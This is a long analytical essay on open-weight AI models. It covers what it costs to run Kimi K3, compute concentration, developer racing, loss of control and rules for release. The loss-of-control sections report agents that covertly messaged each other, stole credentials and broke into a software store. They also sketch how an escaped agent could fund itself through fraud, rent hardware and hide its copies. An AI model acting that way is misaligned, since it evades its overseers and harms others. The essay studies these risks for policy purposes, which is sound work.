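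A popular open model can also become a single point of failure. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open models, a flaw in one model can make the products fail together. If hospitals in twenty countries all build on Kimi K3, they share its mistakes, even though no company can switch them all off. The letter's argument therefore holds only if there are several good open models from different developers.

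The comparison with yeomen also leaves out the cost of running a model. Just as a farmer with seed still needs land, anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it.

### How many copies of Kimi K3 anyone can run

A near-human model is a kind of labour that people can copy, but each copy takes up hardware. Kimi K3 isn't near-human, but an early near-human open model may well be about as large, so K3 is a reasonable basis for estimating how much hardware a copy needs. Running K3 requires accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, with enough combined memory to hold all its weights.

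1. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and each takes up about half a byte. Together they should need 2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.
2. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Since 1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, the weights alone need 18 of them.
3. The real file is 1.56 terabytes, because the format adds a scaling factor to each block of weights and some parts of the model take up more space. That raises the minimum to 20.
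4. The chips also need memory for the text they are working on, and the software has to divide each layer of K3 evenly between them. It can do that with 16 or 32 chips but with no number in between, so the user needs 32.

Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes a run on 32 H100s. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, charged $64 an hour for all 32, a reduced rate that lets it take them back at any time. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, which keeps computing down, but the software has to hold all of them in memory because any of them may be needed next.

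Newer chips have more memory. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a free program for running models, eight Nvidia B300s are enough to run Kimi K3, and they fit in one machine. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) puts the rent of a B300 at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour. At the higher price, renting the machine costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year.

One loaded copy of a model can serve many people at once, because the chips read a block of weights from memory once and use it for everybody's requests. OpenZeka, a Turkish AI company, tested K3 on an eight-chip B300 machine with very short prompts. A single user got 101 tokens a second. With 64 users, each got 27 tokens a second, for a total of 1,728, or 17 times as much output from the same hardware.

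This makes it expensive to own a copy alone. At $24 an hour, a sole user pays about $66 per million tokens, while 64 people sharing the machine pay about $4. Moonshot charges $15. An accountant who wants full independence would pay more than four times Moonshot's price even if she kept the model busy all day.

Real work involves longer prompts. Umans, a small company that sells access to open models, sent a B300 machine 16 requests at once, each with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports that every request still received at least 32 tokens of output a second. If each request counts as one AI worker, a worker costs $1.50 an hour.

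| Who | Hardware | Copies of K3 | AI workers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | One gaming graphics card | 0 | 0 |
| University group | 16 older accelerators (H200s) | 1 | 0 at full speed |
| University with $1 million a year | 4 rented B300 machines | 4 | 64 |
| Large cloud company | 100,000 B300s | 12,500 | 200,000 |

A determined household could do a little better. In the Hugging Face discussion *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, one participant suggests linking 16 of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, but offers no evidence that this works. The computers would cost about $64,000 at their launch price of about $4,000 each. The figures for the university group are better supported, because a user who ran K3 on 16 H200s published the measurements on Hugging Face. That system was fast enough for research but hardly fast enough to run an office, since one person using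 it alone got 16.8 tokens a second and 54 people sharing it got fewer than three each.

The table's number for the cloud company isn't extreme, since xAI installed 100,000 accelerators at one site in Memphis in 2024. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, also counts eight chips per copy and fits up to nine copies in a 72-chip rack.

The figures in the last column could be several times too high or too low. Umans doubled the number of users per machine by having one machine read the prompts and another write the answers. But when it gave K3 long, multi-step tasks, one arrangement of 16 slightly older chips could safely handle only two at a time. The differences between the rows are far larger than these errors.

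### If a few companies own the chips

When everybody has the same weights, the number of AI workers each person or company can run is

AI workers = (chips ÷ chips per copy) × workers per copy

The last two terms are roughly the same for everyone with similar chips, so each party's share of the AI workforce is about equal to its share of the chips. Open weights give the accountant access to AI labour that a supplier might have refused her, but they don't change how much of it she has compared with a cloud company.

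Open weights protect people well from having no AI, but much less well from opponents who have more of it. One good assistant is enough to prepare a tax return or explain a diagnosis, even if somebody else has 200,000. In a lawsuit, an election campaign or a financial market, a person with one assistant is at a disadvantage because the other side's assistants are working against them.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make a broader version of this criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that openness lets people examine, reuse and extend models, but argue that it doesn't by itself make power in AI less concentrated. A company that downloads a free model still needs Nvidia's chips, usually rents them from one of a few large clouds, and reaches its customers through platforms that other large companies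 own. The free tools for building models also tend to come from these companies. Outsiders who build with PyTorch, which Meta created, produce work that Meta can easily use in its own products. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Vipra and Myers West had already described key points in the supply chain for computing power as monopolised by one firm or a handful.

Openness could even make these firms stronger. If models are free but chips are scarce, money that customers would have paid model developers can go to chip owners instead.

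But the same companies would own the chips even if nobody published the weights. Customers would then have to satisfy both the owner of the model and the owner of the hardware, who may be the same company. The three critics are right that publishing the weights isn't enough to spread power widely, but it does remove the model owner's control.

Competition between hosts also limits what any one of them can forbid. Suppose a newspaper wants to use K3 and each host has a 50% chance of turning it away. With seven hosts, the number that offered K3 on OpenRouter on the day of its release, the chance that all of them refuse is

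0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%

A closed model with one supplier would leave the newspaper with a 50% chance of getting nothing. The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the hosts decide independently. If a government orders them all to refuse, or if they all depend on the same nervous chip supplier, seven hosts offer no more protection than one.

Small new hosts can serve K3 without Moonshot's permission. Umans had no arrangement with Moonshot and no advance notice, yet it was serving K3 on the day the weights came out. Hosts above the licence's revenue threshold of $20 million need Moonshot's agreement. The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud that resells models is already above it. Moonshot could therefore influence what the big hosts charge or allow, and Willison found that most of the first seven hosts charged the same as Moonshot. A licence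 without this clause, like that of DeepSeek's R1, would strengthen competition.

Competition among hosts can't bring down the price of chips either, if they all buy from Nvidia. K3 also runs on AMD's hardware, which gives hosts another supplier. AMD says eight of its MI355X accelerators can hold the model. But when chips are short, a host with more customers than it can serve has little reason to lower its prices or take on a controversial client.

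An open model can protect people who never use it. A customer will stay with a closed supplier only if

closed price ≤ open price + extra value of the closed model

If K3 would do the accountant's work for $100 a month and a closed model is worth $50 more to her, the closed model's supplier can't charge her more than $150. The supplier's restrictions are limited in the same way, since she will leave if they outweigh the closed model's advantage. As the closed model's lead over the best open model grows, its supplier can demand more from customers.

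### What smaller models would change

Meta's Muse Glimmer, which runs on one gaming graphics card, has about one-ninetieth as many weights as K3. If a model of that size had near-human capability, any household with such a card could own an AI worker outright.

A cloud company could use the same model to run far more workers than before, so the household's share of the total would still be tiny. But the household would have gone from no workers to one, and that step matters most to the accountant. She could also keep working if every host refused to serve her.

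Small models are already good enough for some jobs. GMI Cloud claims that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, running on one H100 at $2 an hour, can handle most of the coding and reasoning for which businesses use Moonshot's much larger K2.6. GMI rents out H100s, so its claim should be treated with some caution. Hobbyists also run large models on smaller machines. A guide on DEV Community explains how to run K2.6 on a home-built computer with 384 gigabytes of memory, but only by storing the weights at such low precision that the answers get worse.

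If Toner is right about how fast hardware needs fall, households might get near-human models about two years after cloud companies do. By then the companies would have better ones. During those two years, firms with early access to cheap AI labour could also take customers from everyone else.

A household with its own model would also depend on somebody else for the next one. Alexander says in a footnote to the Astral Codex Ten essay that people who hold open weights can use a model but not improve on it. He is right about most owners, who will have neither the chips nor the skill, but this is too strong as a general claim. LMSYS (2026), a research group that makes software for running models, used a cluster of accelerators to give K3 twelve hours of further training, which raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. The best models had mastered that competition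 long before, so the experiment is better evidence that outsiders can retrain K3 than that they can take it beyond Moonshot's own best.

Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that universities are in much the same position, and that even those whose research made leading models possible can hardly get access to the best of them. He co-founded Databricks, which sells services built on open models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the cost of training supports his claim.

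### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Nearly any government whose schools and tax offices run on a closed American model depends on both the company and the US government. In 2026, a US export-control order took two of Anthropic's models offline. The US government can't do the same to a copy of an open model like K3 running on a server in Nairobi.

The country would still need chips, almost all of which come from American companies that use factories in Taiwan. But installed chips keep running for years, so a government using open weights would have time to prepare for the effects of a chip embargo. If the country relied on a closed model instead, the supplier could stop its service within a day.

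Some countries can afford independence on this scale. If a government got the same performance as Umans, it would need 6,250 B300 machines, or 50,000 chips, to give each of 100,000 public employees one AI worker. At $3.00 per chip per hour, this would cost about $1.3 billion a year. Poland could manage that but Malawi could not, though it might still afford a few machines for its hospitals.

For now, the best model such a country can download is probably Chinese. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that, at a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for preventing a "new historical injustice in AI". A government that uses Chinese models depends on Chinese companies for its next one, and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed showed that these companies can stop publishing. The government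 could still keep using the model it had already downloaded, which a customer of a closed supplier cannot do.

It also has to trust what is in the weights. Landay told Krywko that open models might "phone home" with their users' data. Weights can't contact anyone by themselves, so a careful operator can prevent this by running the model on machines with no outside connection. Hidden biases are harder to deal with. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a ministry that downloads a Chinese model may get one shaped by those rules. It can retrain the model, but that fixes only the problems somebody has noticed. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square killings, and published the new version.

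Some American officials would rather keep Chinese models out altogether. Brookings compares this with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left American buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. A ban would also leave American customers with fewer suppliers, unless models such as Amazon's Ergo became good enough to replace the Chinese ones.

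Open weights also give bad governments independence from suppliers. A closed supplier can refuse to help a dictatorship sort through its citizens' messages, but a developer can't block the use of a model the dictatorship has already downloaded. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. That model was weak, so the tool probably mattered little. A near-human model could do the work of thousands of censors for a small authoritarian state that couldn't have built one itself.

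Amodei is more worried about unpublished models. In Anthropic's July statement, he says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them for lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security police. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether Chinese companies also publish models, and he wants to prevent it by restricting China's access to chips.

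He is right that we can't infer from an open K3 what a government keeps to itself, and that citizens with K3 would be poorly matched against a state with a better model and a hundred thousand chips to run it on. But if the chip controls he favors work, they leave the most powerful models with a few American companies and their government. Someone in Warsaw may well prefer that to Chinese dominance, but it doesn't make Poland independent. His argument about secret models also applies to any company or government that keeps its best model private, including democratic governments.

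### Public computers and rights of access

If chips determine how much a person can do with open weights, a government could spread power by sharing out chips. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 accelerators of roughly the H100's generation. If each copy of K3 needed 32 of them, the whole machine could hold 170 copies. That would help British researchers a great deal, but 170 is small next to the 12,500 in the table. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions went further and published Apertus, a fully open model they had trained on a national supercomputer. It has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as K3.

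Microsoft's letter asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools. Many signatories would supply the equipment, so public computing could enrich the same firms that Widder, Whittaker and West worry about. It would still weaken those firms' control, because a public body would decide who uses the machines.

That body would then have power of its own, and a government might be tempted to deny its critics computing time. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Krywko. That might happen, for example, if free models left private developers without enough money to train new ones, so that states had to pay for them and could choose how the models behaved. Public computing is safer if an independent agency allocates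 it and private hosts remain available.

Governments could also give people a legal right to use closed models. Telephone companies in many countries have to serve any lawful customer on the same terms. A similar rule for AI could require a supplier to give reasons and notice before closing an account, and to let customers take their records and fine-tuning examples elsewhere. The accountant would get the best model on the market without needing any chips. The supplier could still filter dangerous requests.

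A right of access depends on courts to enforce it, so it would help someone in a dispute with a company much more than someone whose own government wants to silence them. A copy on a private machine is most useful to the second person. But a household can't run K3, and a right of access could help it years before a near-human model fits on a gaming graphics card.

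## Competition between developers and loss of human control

Two older worries about advanced AI don't depend on what the user wants. Developers might rush to build very capable systems before they know how to make them safe, and a system that can act and do research on its own might stop following anyone's instructions. People who take these dangers seriously disagree about how much open release adds to them.

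### How openness could shrink a leader's margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to do good in the short run and possibly great harm later. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code and research ideas. Copying these costs almost nothing, so more people could use what researchers had already discovered, and progress would probably speed up a little. Faster progress matters most to those who prioritize people alive today, because almost 1% of them die each year and very advanced AI might save many of them. He thought that someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about whether humanity survives the arrival of such AI.

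The harm he feared comes late, as developers approach AI at or above human level. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so several may reach that level at about the same time. A leader with rivals close behind can't stop to finish its safety work without losing its lead. It also can't accept a safety measure that makes its system a hundred times slower, because a rival without the measure would overtake it.

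Suppose a leading company needs four months to test and repair a new agent, with all other development stopped, while its rivals carry on:

lead afterwards = lead at the start − length of the pause

With a six-month lead, the company can finish the four months of safety work and still be two months ahead, but with a one-month lead it ends up three months behind a rival that may have skipped the work. A company that foresees this might stop for one month and do a quarter of the work, or not stop at all. In Bostrom's own example, the safety work takes six months, which would use up even the longer lead.

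The number of rivals matters too. If each of *n* rivals has a probability *q* of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 10%, the probability is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten. Real rivals watch each other, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. But *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a formal model in which more teams and more enmity between them can also make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

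Published weights give rivals less than the code and ideas Bostrom had in mind, because a finished model doesn't show how its developer trained it. When Moonshot publishes a model that is months behind, the leading closed company keeps its whole lead over its nearest closed rival. But the open model does limit how long all the closed companies could usefully slow down together. If they stopped when the best open model was four months behind, and open developers kept up their pace, anyone could download a model as good as theirs about four months later. It might take longer, since some open developers train on closed models' answers and would have no new closed models to learn from.

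### Reasons a closer race might be safer

Bostrom also gave two reasons to think openness could help. Developers are more likely to overestimate a model's safety than its ability, because a weak model fails obvious tests while an unsafe one may appear safe for a long time. Outsiders with access could correct that bias. Openness could also lead developers to expect a share of the benefits of advanced AI even if someone else builds it first, which would give them less reason to cut corners on safety.

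He saw a difficulty with that last hope. A developer could publish freely in the early years, when its ideas would spread anyway before they became dangerous, and stop publishing later. That would bring the early benefits without the late risks, but if a developer can stop whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share anything later. Publishing a model's weights is a firmer commitment than adopting a policy of openness, but it commits the developer only to sharing that model.

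A close race between developers may not be more dangerous than one with a clear leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of players choose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more that round. Games lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won a large prize but risked a setback. Falling behind drove players to take risks. Open models could reduce this risk-taking by helping followers catch up, but they could also increase it by making a lead easier to lose. Real developers have even less reason than the players to account for the full risk, because an AI disaster would hurt everyone, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it.

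Developers can also share technology as part of a bargain. In Stafford and Trager's (2022) model, a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, which in return agrees not to pursue a more dangerous technology. When being first is worth a lot, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Publishing the technology unconditionally is a poor way to reach such a deal, because the laggard gets it without promising anything.

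*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more hopeful account than Bostrom of what happens when a rival catches up. In its model of two firms, the leader may race to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle and then wait. If the follower catches up, both may pause, as long as they aren't too far beyond the safe level. But the firms may also race without pausing, even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

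The outcome depends largely on trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, another two-firm model, described by Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, firms that distrust each other enough always race until disaster strikes. Letting them see each other's work doesn't fully solve this. At middling levels of trust, learning of a rival's decision sooner can make things worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop. An open release shows rivals what a developer had on that day, but not what it is training next, which they would need to know to agree on a pause.

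### Whether compulsory openness would slow the race

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the leading AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Jake Gold, a software engineer, replied the same day in *An open letter to Dario* (2026) that Amodei should instead ask for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. The law would exempt models used only inside a company, and governments could still have access to those models.

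Gold thinks the alternatives would backfire, because regulation meant to restrain the leading companies would end up protecting them. Legislators would need those companies' help to write any technical rule, they would add another rule after every incident, and only large firms could afford the lawyers. He says less about why his own law would slow anyone down. Presumably, if other hosts can sell a company's model from the first day, being first earns the company much less, so it has less reason to spend billions getting there sooner.

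That could well reduce commercial spending. Bostrom thought a general rule forcing developers to be open might reduce investment in research, though he wasn't sure, because it would also save them from duplicating each other's work. He saw lower investment as a drawback, whereas Gold wants it.

The exemption for internal models is the weak point of Gold's law. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and would bring in $20 billion from exclusive sales, but only $3 billion once everyone can host it. Under the law, nobody would build it to sell. But if using it privately for research or trading were worth $8 billion, a company would still build it and keep it internal. Companies would keep competing out of public view, and everyone else would lose the warning they now get from seeing what closed models can do. The law also wouldn't deter a government that wants the model for its army, since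 it wouldn't care about lost sales.

Any model that companies did release would also narrow the leader's margin, since rivals would have the weights the same day. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Gold's law might therefore reduce companies' total spending on AI while increasing the share they spend on keeping up. It would probably slow the sale of better models, but there is little reason to think it would make companies more careful in the last stage of the race.

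### An agent that nobody can switch off

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Researchers try to prevent this through alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intended. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for very capable systems, so it matters what happens when alignment fails.

The operator of a closed model can see every copy and turn them all off, though this is harder than it sounds. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, reports that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they discovered that they could write files to a shared software store, used it to leave each other messages, and overloaded it. OpenAI deleted the messages, cancelled the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw, but agents later broke into the store again and used it to trade passwords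 and techniques. OpenAI could still monitor its own servers and act on what it saw.

The owner of a machine running an open model can switch off only the copies on that machine, and some owners won't want to. In April 2023, within weeks of the first programs that let a language model act by itself, an anonymous developer set one up as "ChaosGPT" and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing because the model was too weak. A near-human agent could also escape control because its owner was careless or it hid its intentions.

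Such an agent would still need three things. The most basic is hardware. If the agent were as large as Kimi K3, each copy would need a machine that rents for about $24 an hour and runs roughly 16 AI workers. It would also need money to pay the rent, so each of the 16 workers would have to earn $1.50 an hour. A near-human agent could probably earn that through online jobs or fraud. If each worker earned $6 an hour, one machine would bring in $96 an hour, enough to rent four machines.

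Staying hidden would be harder, and each additional copy would raise the risk of detection. An agent that rents a hundred machines leaves records of payments, contracts and network traffic, and hosting companies can ask customers to identify themselves. Those machines would give it about 1,600 AI workers, compared with 200,000 for a cloud company with 100,000 chips, so it could hardly win an open contest. It could still steal, sabotage or wait. It would also be difficult to eliminate. If investigators had a 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 hidden copies, they would miss about ten, and anyone who still had the weights could start more. A near-human model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card would be far easier to hide.

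### Whether the closed lead is enough protection

Many safety researchers have assumed that the danger of losing control of AI will appear first in a closed company's laboratory, leaving time to deal with open models. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a post from 2025, gives four reasons to doubt this. Companies may keep an alarming result to themselves. Researchers don't agree on what evidence would count as alarming. Even if one company raised the alarm, others might keep releasing open models, and one such model is enough to create the danger. Governments haven't committed to stopping these releases. The post adds that a ban would have to cover the whole world and that enforcing it might require extreme surveillance, which its author does not want.

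The same author complained in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* that well-known forecasts leave out open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, answered that open models would hardly matter. He argued that if AI starts improving itself quickly, a year-old model will face an "army of superintelligences" able to find and stop anyone who misuses it, though he said he wasn't confident about this. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, from February 2026, replies that this amounts to monitoring AI users worldwide, that other countries wouldn't accept it, and that closed models aren't far enough ahead to do it in time.

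Scott Alexander makes a more modest version of Kokotajlo's argument in the Astral Codex Ten essay. He estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months, and he expects that lead to last. If closed models are aligned and an open one is dangerous, the closed models will have had six months to warn people and prepare, and he thinks defenders will keep the advantage afterwards. A researcher who works on controlling AI argued similarly in the comments on *We Have No Plan* that the world is better off if the more powerful developers have their models under control, because those models can defend against other models and compete with them for resources.

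In the framework they wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

| Position | Assumption about alignment | Assumption about the lag |
|---|---|---|
| *We Have No Plan* | Somebody will run an open model without precautions, even if closed companies control theirs | Too short to agree on worldwide rules |
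| Kokotajlo | The strongest closed systems do what their owners want | About a year, which is decisive if progress is very fast |
| Alexander | Closed models may be aligned by then, though nobody can do it now | About six months, and stable |
| Tse and colleagues | None stated | None, since they want evidence first |

Alexander's reassurance depends on the closed models being aligned. He expects human misuse to cause small disasters that frighten governments into acting, but he doesn't expect the same from a superintelligent AI, which would hide until it was ready. If the closed models are misaligned too, they have no reason to warn anybody. In that case, he says, open models are hardly the main problem, because the companies don't control their own models either. Open release therefore adds most to the danger when closed developers have solved alignment and other people run models without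 the solution.

In that situation a lead probably does help. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a simulation of how attackers and defenders respond to new models, found that a temporary gap in ability protected people, while releasing a model to everybody only sped up both sides. Its estimates of what each model can do came from another language model, so this is weak support. The gap also depends partly on what leading companies choose to release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points out that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later. If a leading company published its best model, Alexander's six-month gap would disappear.

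Pausing to make closed models safe also shortens their developers' lead. If closed developers are six months ahead and pause for four, open developers catch up by about four months, which leaves about two for the warning and preparation Alexander counts on. The pause may still be worth it, because an unaligned closed model can't be trusted to defend anyone, but a plan can't rely on both a long pause and a long lead afterward.

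The framework's position is reasonable for a developer publishing today's models, since nobody has seen an open near-human agent escape. It is less suitable as a rule for future models, because the best evidence that open release makes loss of control worse would be an actual case, and by then the weights would already be out. The framework does address loss of control indirectly, since its "red lines", the results that should stop a release, come from a companion framework that includes it. Developers can also test for it in advance. According to Clark, the start-up Thinking Machines had Apollo Research check its open-weight model Inkling for loss-of-control behaviour before publishing it.

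### Could users of an open model become frontier developers?

In 2016, Alexander objected to the newly founded OpenAI's plan to share its work openly. He explains in the Astral Codex Ten essay that he and others then imagined advanced AI as an algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone who had it to run a leading laboratory. Because advanced AI turned out to need enormous computing power, he thinks people who use open weights can't improve on them, so open weights worry him less.

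A model that can do research weakens this argument, because it supplies some of the skill that its users lack. Clark reports that the open GLM-5.2 scored 42.7% on PostTrainBench+, a test in which an AI system tries to improve small open-weight models, and that Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8 scored 44.3%. The start-up Intology reached 51.6% with Locus, software that turns language models into researchers, and beat the version made by human researchers. That took over 4,000 hours on H100 chips, or about $8,000 at $2 an hour.

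Training a large model from scratch is another matter. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and an H100 manages very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones a second, so the time needed is

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 4 million chip-hours

That is a thousand times as much as Locus used, and would cost about $8 million. GPT-5, which used eleven times as much computing, would cost nearly $90 million. Neither figure includes failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. An open research agent can suggest better experiments, but running them still requires paying for chips.

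Alexander is right about a person with a laptop, and will probably stay right. His argument is weaker for cloud companies and governments that have plenty of chips but little experience of training leading models. Amazon seems to have lacked expertise rather than chips when it built Ergo. An open model that was as good at research as a leading laboratory's staff would give every such organisation that expertise at once. This might create a few dozen new frontier developers rather than millions, but that would be enough to bring back the crowded race that Bostrom described. The leaders would keep some advantage if their private models were even better at research.

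Small users also benefit from other people's improvements. Tse and colleagues warn that a well-funded team can modify a model and publish the result for everyone. Such a team could make the model more capable as well as remove its safeguards. Some improvements also need little data. According to a commenter on *We Have No Plan*, by February 2025 1,000 worked examples were enough to teach Meta's largest Llama 3 model, published in July 2024, to reason at length before answering. Nobody outside the leading companies knew how to do this when the model came out. A model that is harmless when released may therefore have abilities that people learn to bring out later.

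Alexander's remark is about whether users can reach the frontier. That matters for racing, which depends only on the distance between developers, but loss of control depends on how capable the agent is. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of ten. The leading companies would use the same methods to build something stronger, so the new developers might be no closer to them. But a run like Kimi K2.5's would then cost less than $1 million, and a group still a year behind could improve an open model until its owner could no longer reliably control it.

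## Rules for deciding which models may be released

Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, so rules about open weights have to apply mainly before release. Few people in the dispute want either a complete ban or no conditions at all. Amodei opposes a ban, and Z.ai, which publishes some of the best open models, helped write a framework for holding dangerous ones back. The people in the dispute still have to agree on what condition a model should meet before release and who should check that it does.

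### Five possible rules

Governments could leave the decision to developers and rely on ordinary criminal and liability law. This costs small developers nothing, but a company has little reason to consider harm to other people.

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei proposes compulsory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks on every sufficiently capable model. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He doesn't specify how capable a model must be to require testing, who would run the tests, or what would happen to a model that failed. A closed developer could add filters and try again, but an open developer couldn't rely on filters. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, Amodei's rule could soon prevent the release of the best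 open models, even though he isn't asking for a ban.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. Most models would stay free to download. If a model passed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox" but couldn't download the weights. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. The paper acknowledges that some models may eventually be too dangerous to release even under these restrictions, which would leave most of the world without them. Weights given only to verified researchers can also easily leak, as those of Meta's first Llama did within about a week.

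A government could instead require a period of closed use before publication, so that defenders have time to prepare. This works badly if some developers don't have to obey. Suppose an American company would normally publish a dangerous ability three months after the first closed model had it, and a Chinese company after four. If American law adds a six-month wait, the first open release comes after

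min(3 + 6, 4) = 4 months

The American company loses six months and everyone else gains one. If both companies had to wait, everyone would gain six.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a related bargain. The leading American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. These models would need to be good enough to beat Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, and the institute accepts that few models may meet both requirements. There may be none if the best Chinese open model is already too dangerous to pass such an evaluation, since an American model that passes may well be less useful.

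The last option, a ban on using foreign models, would restrict a model based on where it comes from rather than what it can do. Amodei thinks the ban would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Cost to small developers | Does it bind foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | None | The developer | None | No |
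| Compulsory testing | Ability above a set level | A government or approved tester | Little below that level, possibly a lot above it | Fully only by international agreement |
| Tiered release | Measured risk | Developers, using shared standards | Access checks and secure servers | If their governments adopt the standards |
| Delayed release | A new model, or one above a set level | A legislature | Months of hosting before release | Fully only by international agreement |
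| Ban on foreign models | The developer's country | A government | Fewer cheap models to build on | It costs them customers but doesn't stop their releases |

A government has some influence over foreign developers through the companies that distribute their models. The United States could forbid Hugging Face and American cloud providers from offering untested models, but people could still download them from ModelScope, a Chinese site. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate to prevent the use of biological weapons, since that is in its interest too.

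### What a test can show

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang considers this the main limitation of testing before release.

Suppose a tester tries 100 times to make a model complete an attack, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance at one in twenty gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible:

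(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3%

If criminals then made 10,000 attempts, about 300 could succeed. More tests would lower the limit, but only for the kinds of attack the tester thought of.

The burden of proof therefore matters a lot. If developers may release a model unless a test finds danger, some dangerous models will be released. If they must first prove that a model is safe, perhaps no very capable model will qualify. Zhang adds that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting a release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for doing it.

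Regulators also have to decide which models to test. They could set a threshold for the computing used in training, which they can find out fairly easily, but the amount needed for a given ability falls over time. If it fell by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer could match an older model with a ninth of the computing and avoid the tests. A revenue threshold protects small companies, but a small company can publish a dangerous model. Ability is the best criterion in principle, though a developer would have to pay for some testing to learn that its model was exempt.

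### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026 is a detailed attempt at a conditional rule for open models. It is voluntary, and applies only to models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier. A developer that follows it considers four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where and how people will run the model, and what oversight they will have.
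- Threat source: who or what might cause harm. Possible attackers range from ordinary users, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with the resources of a model developer. Accidents count as well.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do without its safeguards, especially at the steps where attackers usually get stuck.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by updating software quickly or checking orders for DNA.

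Environment, threat source and capability together determine how much danger a release creates. A release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable after defenders have prepared.

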